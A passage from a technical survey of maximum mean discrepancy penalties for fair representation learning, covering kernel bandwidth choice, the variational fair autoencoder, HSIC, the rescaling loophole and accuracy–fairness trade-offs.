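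Random Fourier features also weaken the guarantee, because a fixed set of 500, like any finite list of features, misses some differences that the full RBF kernel would detect. Drawing new frequencies for each batch reduces this problem, because a difference that one set misses may show up in the next.

The kernel and the random features printed in the autoencoder paper do not match, which matters to anyone who reimplements the formula. Louizos and colleagues give the kernel as exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) and the features as cosines of √(2/γ) times a standard normal projection of z. If w is standard normal, then E cos(swt) = exp(−s²t²/2), so the printed kernel requires the scale s = √(2γ). The printed scale instead produces the kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/γ), which equals the printed one only when γ = 1.

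*Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) repeats the feature formula and sets γ to twice the number of coordinates in z. For 50 coordinates, this gives a bandwidth of σ = 7.1 under the feature formula but σ = 0.071 under the printed kernel. Two random points from a standard normal distribution in 50 dimensions are typically about 10 apart, so a bandwidth of 0.071 would make every kernel value practically zero. This suggests that the feature formula is the intended one and that the kernel uses another convention for γ. *KINDER* (2026), a later method for removing sensitive attributes, avoids the ambiguity by writing the kernel with its bandwidth squared in the denominator.

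### The variational fair autoencoder

The model of Louizos and colleagues combines the MMD penalty with a second way of removing the sensitive attribute. It builds on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each person, from which the model draws z at random. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds x from z. In the fair version, the decoder also receives the sensitive attribute a. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

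log p(x | a) ≥ E log p(x | z, a) − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)).

The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curve q for this person is from the prior p(z). The prior is a standard bell curve that is the same for every group.

The prior separates z from a by increasing the training loss when z carries more information. The more precisely z describes a person, the further q must be from the prior. The decoder already receives a, so copying a into z would increase the loss without improving the reconstruction. But the encoder also takes a as an input, so this model, unlike the basic method, requires the group of every new applicant.

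An encoder trained only to rebuild x could discard information needed to predict y, especially when y and a are correlated. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a second layer. The model assumes that y and a second hidden variable, which captures variation among people with the same outcome, together produce z, and that z and a together produce x. A classifier that predicts y from z is trained jointly with the rest of the model, and α sets the weight of its loss. When a person's outcome is missing, the model uses the classifier's prediction instead.

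The representation z still depends on a, even though the model assumes they are independent. Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018) showed in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* that z would be independent of a if the model described the data correctly, there were unlimited data, and the encoder matched the model's exact posterior distribution of z given the data. Real encoders only approximate this posterior, and the fair autoencoder's model treats y as independent of a, which is false for most of these datasets.

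The problem shows up in the bank's figures from the first section's table, where 20% of the 440 borrowers who repaid were under 25, compared with 38% of the 560 who did not. If z contained only a perfect prediction of y, it would still reveal something about age, and a classifier that approved everyone predicted to repay would approve 50% of the older group and 30% of the younger. The classifier term trains the encoder to put this information about y into z.

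To counter this, Louizos and colleagues subtract β × MMD²(Z₀, Z₁) from the quantity that training maximises, where β corresponds to λ. They also multiply the penalty by the batch size, to keep it on a similar scale to the lower bound, and tune its strength on validation data. With the batch size included, the multiplier for the face images is 20,000, whereas *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses a weight of 10 in a similar autoencoder. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rest of the loss is the same.

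The two autoencoders also apply the penalty to different quantities. Louizos and colleagues apply it to random draws of z and make predictions from such draws, because they found that the noise helps to hide the attribute. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* penalises the means of the bell curves and uses those means afterwards. The safest choice is to penalise whatever other people will receive. Suppose everyone in one group has mean 0 and variance 1, while the means in the other group follow a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 0.5, and each person's own variance is also 0.5. The random draws then have the same distribution in both groups, but anyone who sees the means can distinguish the groups perfectly.

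### Results of the autoencoder

Louizos and colleagues tested for leakage with two probes, logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a random forest. They also measured the demographic parity gap. The results on the three fairness datasets were as follows:

- On Adult, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues had better accuracy and a smaller parity gap than the autoencoder, despite the leakage described earlier. Adding the MMD term to the autoencoder reduced the gap considerably.
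- On German Credit, neither probe found the attribute in any method's representation. The MMD term still reduced the parity gap, with similar accuracy.
- On Heritage Health, both probes detected the attribute without the MMD term. With it, only the random forest beat chance.

The Health result is little evidence of how useful the representations are, because only 15% of the patients went to hospital and every classifier predicted that nobody would. The original paper's text probably swaps the sensitive attributes for Adult and German Credit. It gives age for Adult and sex for German Credit, but the paper's plot of the Adult representations colours people by sex. Botros and Tomczak, who used the same data splits, give sex for Adult and age for German Credit. If the attributes were swapped, the unreliable coding of sex in German Credit does not affect these results.

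The other experiments hid attributes that were not demographic. On Amazon reviews, the task was to predict whether a review was positive while hiding which of two product categories it came from. Over twelve pairs of categories, a random forest identified the category with an accuracy of 0.533 to 0.562, where chance was 0.5. Logistic regression, though a weaker type of probe, was more accurate on every pair, at 0.562 to 0.599. An accuracy of 0.599 between groups of equal size implies that some classifier on z has a parity gap of about 20 points, so the groups could still be treated substantially differently even when the probes score this low.

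The last experiment used the face recognition task from the first section, with photographs from the Extended Yale B dataset. The table shows the original results alongside those from a later rerun by Lopez and colleagues, all as percentage accuracies.

| | Lighting, linear probe | Lighting, random forest | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels (Louizos and colleagues) | 96.1 | 95.2 | 78 |
| Autoencoder with MMD (Louizos and colleagues) | 56.5 | 43.5 | 84.6 |
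| Autoencoder without MMD (Lopez and colleagues) | 99 | 77 | 74 |
| Autoencoder with MMD (Lopez and colleagues) | 58 | 49 | 69 |

Louizos and colleagues concluded that removing information about lighting improved recognition. But their baseline was a classifier on raw pixels, so the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the autoencoder. The rerun separates the two effects. With the prior alone, a linear probe could still predict the lighting almost perfectly from the representation. The MMD term removed much of this information but lowered identity accuracy by five points. Lopez and colleagues attribute their lower scores to differences in preprocessing.

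Random guessing among five equally common lighting conditions would be right 20% of the time, so about half of the gap between 96.1% and chance remained. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) later used an adversarial method to reduce lighting accuracy to 40% while raising identity accuracy to 89%. The autoencoder was a clear advance on matching averages in its time, but probes in its own paper showed leakage, and a later audit, discussed below, found more leakage on demographic data.

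### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a closely related penalty. It uses one kernel for z and another for a, and measures the squared size of the covariance between the feature vectors these kernels define. When a is discrete, a natural choice for its kernel is 1 if two people are in the same group and 0 otherwise. A person's feature vector then has one coordinate per group, with a 1 for their own group and 0 for the others.

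Let πₖ be the share of people in group k, μₖ the group's average position in the feature space of z, and μ the average over everyone. The covariance between φ(z) and membership of group k is πₖμₖ − πₖμ = πₖ(μₖ − μ). Adding up the squared lengths gives

HSIC = Σₖ πₖ² ‖μₖ − μ‖² = Σₖ πₖ² MMD²(Zₖ, Z).

This is the multi-group penalty above, with each group weighted by the square of its share. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, it simplifies to 2p²(1 − p)² MMD²(Z₀, Z₁). Lopez and colleagues proved the general relation between the two measures. The last line of their proof omits the factor of 2, but this makes no practical difference because the penalty weight can include it.

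The group shares have a larger effect on the multiplier, which is 0.125 for two equal groups but only 0.0045 when one group has 5% of the people. With the same weight, the penalty for a given MMD is therefore about 28 times smaller in the second case, so anyone who replaces MMD with HSIC needs to retune the weight.

HSIC's main advantage is that it also handles continuous attributes, such as age in years, without sorting people into bands. Lopez and colleagues used it to hide the exact direction of the light in the Yale B photographs. Identity accuracy was 75% with HSIC and 69% with the MMD penalty, and a random forest's error in predicting the direction rose from 24 to 36 degrees. But a linear probe recovered the lighting group 71% of the time with HSIC and 58% with MMD, so HSIC removed less lighting information by that measure.

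KINDER uses the same pair of kernels and starts from the groups' average positions to find which directions in feature space to erase. HSIC can also measure the dependence between a model's predictions and the attribute, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists that version alongside MMD between representations.

### A recent use on graphs

MMD penalties remain in use as one part of larger systems. Park and Lim (2025), in *FnRGNN*, applied one to a graph neural network, which represents each person in a network by combining their own features with those of their neighbours. The task was to predict a number, such as a basketball player's minutes per game. Their loss has three terms:

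(squared prediction error) + λ₁ × MMD² between the groups' representations + λ₂ × (difference between the groups' predictions).

They also reduced the influence of links between people in different groups, and computed the fairness terms on 500 sampled people per group.

The researchers removed each part in turn and retrained the model to see what that part contributed. Without the MMD term, prediction error and the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions were both higher on all four datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. On the Pokec-z social network, for example, removing the term raised the error from 0.062 to 0.085 and the distance from 0.0055 to 0.011.

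Surprisingly, the fairness penalty reduced prediction error, and Park and Lim do not establish why. It may act as regularisation, limiting how closely the network fits its training data. Park and Lim evaluated only the predictions and trained no probes on the representations, so their results do not show how much information about the sensitive attribute the representations retained.

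## How does the kernel bandwidth change what the penalty detects?

The bandwidth σ sets the distance over which two representations count as similar. The penalty for the same two groups can be large at one bandwidth and almost zero at another, even though a probe could tell the groups apart equally well in both cases.

### Very large and very small bandwidths

When σ is much larger than the distances between representations, the kernel is close to

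k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / (2σ²).

Putting this into the formula for squared MMD cancels the 1s and leaves

MMD² ≈ (2 E‖X − Y‖² − E‖X − X′‖² − E‖Y − Y′‖²) / (2σ²).

Let V_P and V_Q be the total variances of the two groups, added up over the coordinates of z, and let δ be the difference between their means. Then E‖X − X′‖² = 2V_P, E‖Y − Y′‖² = 2V_Q and E‖X − Y‖² = V_P + V_Q + ‖δ‖². The variances cancel, so

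MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / σ².

A very wide kernel therefore matches only the means, like the linear kernel. Differences in spread appear only in the next term of the expansion. For one coordinate and equal means, that term is 3(V_P − V_Q)² / (4σ⁴), which shrinks much faster than the mean term as σ grows. Raising the penalty weight λ in proportion to σ² would keep the penalty on mean differences from shrinking, but the penalty on all other differences would still shrink.

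When σ is very small, each point is similar only to itself. In the earlier example, with one group at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 3, 4 and 5, setting σ = 0.1 gives even neighbouring points a kernel value of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The biased estimate is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.667 and the unbiased estimate is 0, and small movements of the points change neither. The gradient also contains these tiny kernel values, so training leaves every point where it is. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) points out that the kernel table loses all information about the data at both extremes, because it has 1s only on the diagonal when σ is tiny and 1s everywhere when σ is huge.

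Whether a bandwidth is small depends on the distances between points in the data. With 50 coordinates of unit variance, two points are typically about 10 apart, and σ = 1 is then as narrow as σ = 0.1 would be for points 1 apart.

With many coordinates, a bandwidth that is too small weakens the penalty far more than one that is too large. Reddi and colleagues studied two normal distributions with different means and the same spread s in each of r coordinates. Squared MMD shrinks exponentially with r if the bandwidth σ grows more slowly than s√r, but only polynomially if it grows faster. For example, with 100 coordinates, s = 1 and means 1 apart, squared MMD is 0.0036 at σ = 10, 0.0001 at σ = 100 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ at σ = 1. A larger λ can make up for the second value but not the third. In their approximation, squared MMD is largest at σ = s√r, which is 10 in this example. With 50 coordinates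 it is 7.1, the bandwidth that Botros and Tomczak's feature formula implies.

### Coarse and fine differences

Between these extremes, the effect of σ follows from the frequency form of MMD given earlier. The frequency weights have a standard deviation of 1/σ, so a larger σ concentrates them on low frequencies, which describe broad differences between the groups. A pattern that repeats every L units along z has frequency 2π/L and a weight of exp(−2π²σ²/L²) relative to the peak. This weight is 82% for L = 10σ, 29% for L = 4σ and 0.7% for L = 2σ.

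The table gives the squared MMD for three pairs of groups with one-dimensional representations. In the first pair, both groups are normally distributed with variance 1, and their means are 1 apart. In the second, both are normally distributed with the same mean, but their variances are 1 and 2. In the third, one group's density is the standard normal density multiplied by 1 + cos(2πz) and the other's is the same density multiplied by 1 − cos(2πz), so the groups are concentrated in alternating stripes half a unit wide. The last row gives the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe.

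| σ | Different means | Different variances | Alternating stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00007 | under 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Best probe | 69% | 58% | 82% |

The stripes are the easiest pair for a probe to distinguish, but only the narrow kernel penalizes them substantially. At σ = 1, which looks like a typical choice for data with unit variance, an encoder that turned the first pair into the third would reduce its penalty by more than 99.99% while making the groups easier to tell apart.

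The first column also shows why penalty values at different bandwidths cannot be compared. The same two distributions give a squared MMD of 0.177 at σ = 1 and 0.010 at σ = 10, so the lower value does not mean that more demographic information has been removed. A fall in the penalty during training is meaningful only if the bandwidth and the scale of z stay the same.

The useful range of λ also changes with the bandwidth. Rustamov (2019), in *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, warns that trying the same short list of weights at several bandwidths amounts to testing very different penalty strengths, which may lead to a poor choice of model. The autoencoders in that work use MMD to push the distribution of z towards a standard normal. Rustamov divides the unbiased estimate of squared MMD by the standard deviation it would have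 if z already followed that distribution. In that case, the result has mean 0 and variance 1 at any bandwidth and in any number of dimensions. For two demographic groups, repeatedly shuffling the group labels would provide an estimate of the corresponding standard deviation.

### The rescaling loophole

Multiplying every representation by a constant c multiplies every distance by c. This has the same effect on the kernel as dividing the bandwidth by c:

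MMD²(cZ₀, cZ₁) at bandwidth σ = MMD²(Z₀, Z₁) at bandwidth σ/c.

An encoder can therefore lower a fixed-bandwidth penalty just by shrinking its output. For the two bell curves with different means and σ = 1, multiplying z by 0.1 reduces squared MMD from 0.177 to 0.010, and multiplying z by 0.01 reduces squared MMD to 0.0001. The best probe still scores 69%. If the encoder multiplies z by c, a classifier with score w · z + b can compensate by using the weights w/c, since (w/c) · (cz) = w · z. The prediction error stays the same and the total loss falls, but all the demographic information remains.

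Stretching z can also lower the penalty, because it makes the kernel too narrow relative to the distances between points. The biased estimator limits this drop, since it approaches 1/m + 1/n instead of zero as the points move apart. Shrinking z, however, can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Penalising large classifier weights during training can discourage shrinking, but anyone who later trains their own classifier can rescale z first.

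### Fixing the scale of z

The most direct remedy is to normalise z before computing the penalty. Rustamov shifts and scales each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 in every batch, with no learned rescaling afterwards, so a single bandwidth works throughout training. Rustamov notes that without normalisation, when the points are far apart, a small fixed bandwidth can make the gradients so weak that learning becomes difficult or impossible.

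For a fairness penalty, the mean and variance used for normalisation must come from both groups together. Normalising each group separately would keep the penalty from detecting differences in mean and spread, and those differences would return when the encoder processed an applicant whose group was unknown.

A prior on z also fixes its scale. In the variational fair autoencoder, the KL term draws each person's bell curve towards a standard one, which penalizes shrinking all the representations. How well this works depends on the weight of the KL term relative to the MMD penalty. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead uses MMD to match representations to a uniform distribution on a hypersphere, where every z has the same length. The uniform target also discourages the encoder from crowding everyone into a small patch of the sphere, which fixing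 the length alone would allow. In one test on face photographs, giving some weight to a global matching term improved both accuracy and fairness, though this was at one penalty strength and with a single random seed.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, avoid most of the problem by limiting what the encoder can do. They start with finished text embeddings, vectors that represent words or passages, and remove gender or race by projecting them onto a smaller subspace. An orthogonal projection drops some directions and leaves lengths in the remaining directions unchanged, so it cannot lower the penalty by shrinking them. Their loss combines squared MMD with a term that keeps the learned matrix close to an orthogonal projection, and after training they replace the matrix with the nearest exact projection.

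They also found it useful to treat the means separately. An RBF penalty does not explicitly force the means to match, so a linear probe may still recover the attribute. One version of their method therefore first applies LEACE, an existing technique that removes what linear classifiers can use, then applies the MMD penalty to what is left.

### The median heuristic

Another approach recalculates σ from the data, so that shrinking z also shrinks σ and leaves the penalty unchanged. The usual rule, the median heuristic, bases σ on the median distance between all pairs of people in the two groups combined. Garreau and colleagues divide this median by √2, others do not, and some use a different quantile. Saillenfest and Lemberger use the mean distance. For the integers 0 to 5, the median of the 15 distances is 2, so σ is 2, or 1.41 if divided by √2.

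Rustamov points out that recalculating σ for each batch varies the strength of the penalty from batch to batch. The scale of z can also drift if the training code treats σ as a constant when it computes the gradient. A step can then still shrink z slightly, but the next batch lowers σ to match, so the shrinking brings no lasting reduction in the penalty.

The heuristic has some theoretical support when the groups differ in their means. With 100 coordinates of unit variance, the median distance is about 14.1, and dividing by √2 gives 10, the best bandwidth in the earlier example. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues with normal distributions that differed in mean, the heuristic gave the MMD test its greatest power, or chance of detecting the difference. For the same kind of difference, *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives*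 (2014) shows that power barely depends on the bandwidth once it is at least of order √r, while smaller bandwidths typically do worse. But Reddi and colleagues also found that the heuristic fails with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of its square. In that case, the heuristic's bandwidth makes squared MMD exponentially small as coordinates are added, and larger bandwidths give more power.

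For a fairness penalty, differences on a finer scale than the overall spread of the data are the bigger concern. Garreau and colleagues compared the median heuristic with the bandwidth that maximises test power. The two were almost identical when the groups' means were far apart, but when the groups differed only in variance, the median was too large for the scale of the difference. This sometimes weakened the test only slightly, because evidence accumulated at a similar rate with both bandwidths when the difference in variance was modest. Garreau and colleagues still suspect that the heuristic is a poor choice for many tasks where the distributions are not well separated.

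A successful penalty creates that situation. As the groups' distributions move together, the remaining differences may become finer, but the median distance still reflects the spread of the whole population. In the stripes example, the pooled data follow a standard normal distribution, so the median distance is 0.95. Using this as σ gives a squared MMD of 0.000005, even though a probe can still reach 82%.

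An encoder can also exploit the heuristic by scaling coordinates unequally. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calculates that the squared median distance is roughly twice the total variance of z, so the coordinates with the largest variance mostly determine the bandwidth. Suppose the groups' means are 1 apart on one coordinate, and ten other coordinates have the same distribution in both groups. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the heuristic with the √2 gives a squared MMD of about 0.030. If the encoder multiplies the ten irrelevant coordinates by 10, the bandwidth rises from about 3 to 31 and the squared MMD falls to 0.0004. The first coordinate is unchanged, so a probe that uses it still predicts the group with 69% accuracy. Normalising each coordinate first would prevent this particular exploit.

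Two recent studies outside fairness support the median heuristic as a default. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) compared the median with multiples of it and found the median reliable. *Nonparametric Deconvolution and Denoising using Simulation Based Inference* (2026) used nine bandwidths based on quantiles of the distances and multiplied them all by factors from 0.1 to 5. Moderate changes made little difference, but one measure of error rose at a factor of 5. Both studies measured how accurately a method recovered unknown quantities. Hiding a sensitive attribute is a stricter requirement, because a probe can use any difference that remains.

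### Several bandwidths, or a learned one

When kernels with different bandwidths are summed, their squared MMDs also sum, so in principle the penalty responds to both broad and fine differences. With σ = 0.1, 1 and 10, the total for the striped groups is 0.116, and almost all of it comes from the narrowest kernel.

However, one bandwidth can dominate the sum, as Rustamov warns. In the example with 100 coordinates, adding kernels at σ = 1, 10 and 100 gives a total of 0.0037, of which σ = 10 contributes 97% and σ = 1 practically nothing. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty without removing the fine differences that the narrow kernel is meant to detect. Rustamov proposes dividing each term by its standard deviation under chance, which puts the terms on a common scale. But if no two people in a batch are within a few bandwidths of each other, the narrow kernel still provides no information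 about how the groups differ.

A sum of kernels may also be no better than one good bandwidth. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026), which uses MMD to help language models predict numbers, found that mixtures of kernels helped little and sometimes did slightly worse than the best single bandwidth. The paper chose that bandwidth by comparing prediction accuracy across a range of values. A fairness researcher would need to train probes at each bandwidth to make the equivalent choice.

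The bandwidth can also be learned. The standard criterion, which appears in Garreau and colleagues' comparison, is to choose the σ that maximises test power, estimated by dividing squared MMD by a measure of its variability. Training would alternate between finding the bandwidth that best separates the current groups and updating the encoder to reduce the difference. (MMD-B-Fair, covered later, uses a grid of kernels.) Alternating this way can track differences as they become finer, but it brings back the contest between opposing objectives that a fixed MMD formula was meant to avoid. The choice of σ is also noisy in small batches, and a single bandwidth may miss a difference at another scale.

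### What happens when researchers vary the bandwidth

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) varied the bandwidth of an MMD penalty in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. To equalise false positive rates, they applied the penalty to predicted probabilities instead of representations, and only among people whose true outcome was negative. They used the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖² / l²), so their length l corresponds to σ = l/√2.

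Prost and colleagues tested a range of kernel lengths l at three penalty weights. Accuracy fell slightly as l decreased from 10 to 0.1 (σ from 7.1 to 0.07), then dropped sharply below that. The gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate lengths. The best compromise was at l between about 0.1 and 0.5, or σ between 0.07 and 0.35, which is close to the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. They suggest this rule of thumb should work for other distributions too, but tested it on only one dataset.

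They think accuracy drops because narrow kernels are more sensitive, so that any difference produces a larger MMD. This cannot be the whole explanation, because squared MMD falls again once σ is well below the spread of the data, as in the table above. Another possible cause is noise, since at a small bandwidth the gradient depends on the few pairs that happen to be close together.

Two later sweeps used relatives of MMD. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* penalises the difference between the groups' predictions, using the same three kernel averages as MMD but taking their logarithms first. Its sweep used Adult, with sex as the attribute. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation into a part for prediction and a part for sensitive information, and penalises the HSIC between the first part and the attribute. Its sweep used CelebA, a collection of celebrity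 photographs. The task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, and the attribute was gender. The performance measure was average precision, which is high when the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The table gives all results as percentages and gaps in percentage points. The unpenalised Cauchy–Schwarz figures come from that paper's main experiment.

| σ | Cauchy–Schwarz: accuracy | Cauchy–Schwarz: parity gap | FairSplit: average precision | FairSplit: parity gap |
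|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6 | 16.5 | 84.5 | 52.8 |
| 0.5 | 24.8 | 4.3 | – | – |
| 1 | 24.8 | 3.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 76.9 | 12.8 | 80.8 | 24.7 |
| 3 | – | – | 80.7 | 19.9 |
| 4 | – | – | 81.0 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 22.2 | 80.4 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 85.5 | 20.3 | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| 15 | 84.5 | 16.4 | – | – |
| 20 | 85.0 | 19.4 | – | – |

The small parity gaps at σ ≤ 1 in the Cauchy–Schwarz sweep are worthless, because the classifier's accuracy was only 24.8%. About a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a classifier would be about this accurate if it predicted that everyone does. The paper describes the classifier as nearly random, but its AUC was still about 85%, so its scores ranked people well. The problem was probably where those scores fell relative to the cut-off.

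The paper concludes that the method is not very sensitive to bandwidth within a reasonable range, but its results give little support for this. From σ = 5 upwards, the parity gap was about as large as without a penalty, or larger. One possible reason is that predictions lie between 0 and 1, so at σ = 5 every kernel value is at least 0.98 and the penalty is very weak. The sweep also conflicts with other results in the paper. The main experiment reports a gap of 2.4 points, with its bandwidth given as σ = 10 in one place and as the median heuristic in another. A comparison of kernels at σ = 1 reports 84.7% accuracy for the Gaussian kernel, while the sweep reports 24.8%. The sweep is therefore poor evidence about which bandwidth to use.

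FairSplit's results are more consistent. Every bandwidth reduced the parity gap by 53% to 65%, averaged over five runs, and average precision fell by 3.5 to 5.2 points. Removing the HSIC penalty on the part used for prediction eliminated the improvement in fairness, which suggests that the sweep tested the kernel term and not just the rest of the method. The type of kernel mattered more than the bandwidth, since a Laplacian kernel at σ = 5 reduced the gap by only 33%. But the bandwidths covered only a fivefold range, and other terms in the loss pull representations towards the averages for their class or group, which may help keep distances in a suitable range.

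For two groups, HSIC is closely related to squared MMD, so of the three sweeps, FairSplit's is the closest to an MMD penalty on representations. Like the other two papers, FairSplit measured the model's decisions and did not train probes at each bandwidth. A penalty with a wide kernel could match only the groups' means and do well on such a test, but still leave differences in z that someone else's classifier could use.

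## What does a larger penalty weight cost in accuracy?

The penalty weight λ sets how much the prediction loss can rise in exchange for a given reduction in squared MMD. Training minimises L = T + λM, where T is the average prediction loss and M is squared MMD. At the minimum, any change to the encoder that lowers M by 0.01 must raise T by at least 0.01λ, because otherwise the change would lower L. At λ = 0, differences between the groups are not penalised. At a very large λ, the encoder may give everyone the same z, which makes the MMD zero but leaves a classifier with no information to predict from.

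Some of the accuracy lost between these extremes is unavoidable when the groups have different base rates. The rest is lost because training does not find the best available encoder.

### Why the useful range of λ varies

A penalty weight of λ = 10 can overwhelm the prediction loss in one model and have almost no effect in another, partly because the size of the penalty depends on the bandwidth σ. In the previous section's example of two bell curves with different means, λ must be about 18 times larger at σ = 10 than at σ = 1 for the penalty term to have the same size.

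The scale of T matters just as much. Code that sums the prediction loss over a batch of 100 people, instead of averaging it, makes T 100 times larger, so λ must also be 100 times larger to keep the same balance. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested three fairness penalties over different ranges of λ because the penalties had different scales.

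Batch size limits how large λ can usefully be, because λ also multiplies the noise in the penalty. Suppose both groups follow a standard normal distribution and σ = 1, so the true squared MMD is zero. With 16 people from each group, the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is as large as the true squared MMD for groups half a standard deviation apart. With 128 people from each group, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.006. In small batches, a large λ therefore pushes the encoder to remove differences that exist only in the current batch.

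### Tracing a trade-off curve

Researchers can't tell in advance which value of λ to use, so they retrain the model at several values and plot accuracy against a measure of fairness. The values usually grow by a constant factor. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used ten weights from 0.001 to 10, each about 2.8 times the one before. The points that no other point beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and the user picks one of them.

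The curve also provides a check on training. Suppose λ₂ is larger than λ₁, and training finds the exact minimum for both, with losses T₁ and T₂ and squared MMDs M₁ and M₂. Each solution must be at least as good as the other at its own weight:

T₁ + λ₁M₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁M₂ and T₂ + λ₂M₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂M₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling T₁ and T₂ gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(M₂ − M₁) ≤ 0, so M₂ cannot exceed M₁. If the training MMD rises with λ by more than the noise between runs, at least one run did not reach its minimum.

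### Setting a target distance instead

Lopotenco, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Representation Learning with Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distance Constraint*, let the user choose the largest acceptable MMD, δ, and search for the weight automatically. The method starts from a representation trained without a penalty and a range of possible weights. It then repeats these steps:

1. Set λ to the midpoint of the range.
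2. Minimise the penalised loss by gradient descent, starting from the previous representation.
3. If the MMD between the groups is still δ or more, make λ the new bottom of the range.
4. If the MMD between the new representation and the original one is at least a second limit, ρ, make λ the new top of the range.
5. Stop if both distances are within their limits.

A target is easier to interpret than a weight, but it still depends on the bandwidth and the scale of z. The search can also get stuck, because if a weight fails both tests, the top and bottom of the range become equal and the search tries the same weight in every later round. The limit ρ does little to protect accuracy because it limits only the distance between whole distributions. Shuffling representations among people at random would leave that distance at zero but make the representations useless for prediction, and only the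 original loss guards against this.

Sometimes no weight selects the best encoder for a given limit on MMD. Suppose the only possible encoders have (T, M) equal to (0.15, 0.10), (0.19, 0.04) and (0.20, 0). If the user will accept a squared MMD of up to 0.05, the encoder with T = 0.19 is the best choice. But the encoder with T = 0.15 has the lowest total loss when λ is below 0.5, and the one with T = 0.20 has the lowest when λ is above 0.5. A search over λ would therefore skip the encoder with T = 0.19.

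Lopotenco and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 records from Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They plotted the records with t-SNE, which places similar records close together on a two-dimensional map. When δ was about a fiftieth of the original MMD, men and women were scattered across the map while the income classes stayed fairly separate. The researchers judged this from plots and trained no probes or classifiers, so the test shows that the search can reach a target but doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost in doing so.

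### The loss that no encoder can avoid

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If the representation z is independent of group membership, every classifier on z satisfies demographic parity, so the result applies to any encoder that achieves independence, however it was trained.

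The proof is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, and let q be the share of people predicted positive, which is the same in both groups. False positives raise the predicted share above the base rate and false negatives lower it, so in group a

q − pₐ = (false positives − false negatives) / (size of group a).

The error rate eₐ is the sum of the same two counts divided by the size of the group, so it is at least |q − pₐ|. Therefore

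e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Suppose two groups, each with 1,000 people, have base rates of 0.30 and 0.10. Under parity, their error rates must add up to at least 0.20. Because the groups are equal in size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, which is at least 10%, so accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The table shows the best possible results at several values of q, where the classifier makes only the errors that parity requires.

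| Share predicted positive in both groups | Errors, base rate 0.30 | Errors, base rate 0.10 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 200 | 0 | 90% |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| 30% | 0 | 200 | 90% |

Accuracy is the same for any q from 10% to 30%, but q determines who is misclassified. At 10%, the classifier rejects 200 people in the first group who would have had a positive outcome. At 30%, it accepts 200 people in the second group who will have a negative one. For every q in this range, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) addresses this problem by proposing to match the groups separately within each outcome, which the next section covers.

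If the parity gap is small but not zero, the error rates must add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the gap. In the example, allowing a gap of 5 points raises the accuracy ceiling from 90% to 92.5%, and a gap of 20 points removes the ceiling.

The bound caps accuracy but doesn't predict how much accuracy a real model will lose. In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. When groups differ in size, overall error is at least the smaller group's share times the base-rate difference, which here is 0.327 × 0.197, or 6.4%. But their network without any fairness penalty already had an error of 15.7%, and its error rates in the two groups added up to 27.5%, so the bound doesn't rule out this network reaching parity without losing accuracy.

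A newer bound is more informative for imperfect classifiers. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, measure how well a classifier separates the outcomes in a group by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. They prove that

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (base-rate difference) ≤ (parity gap) + (error-rate gap),

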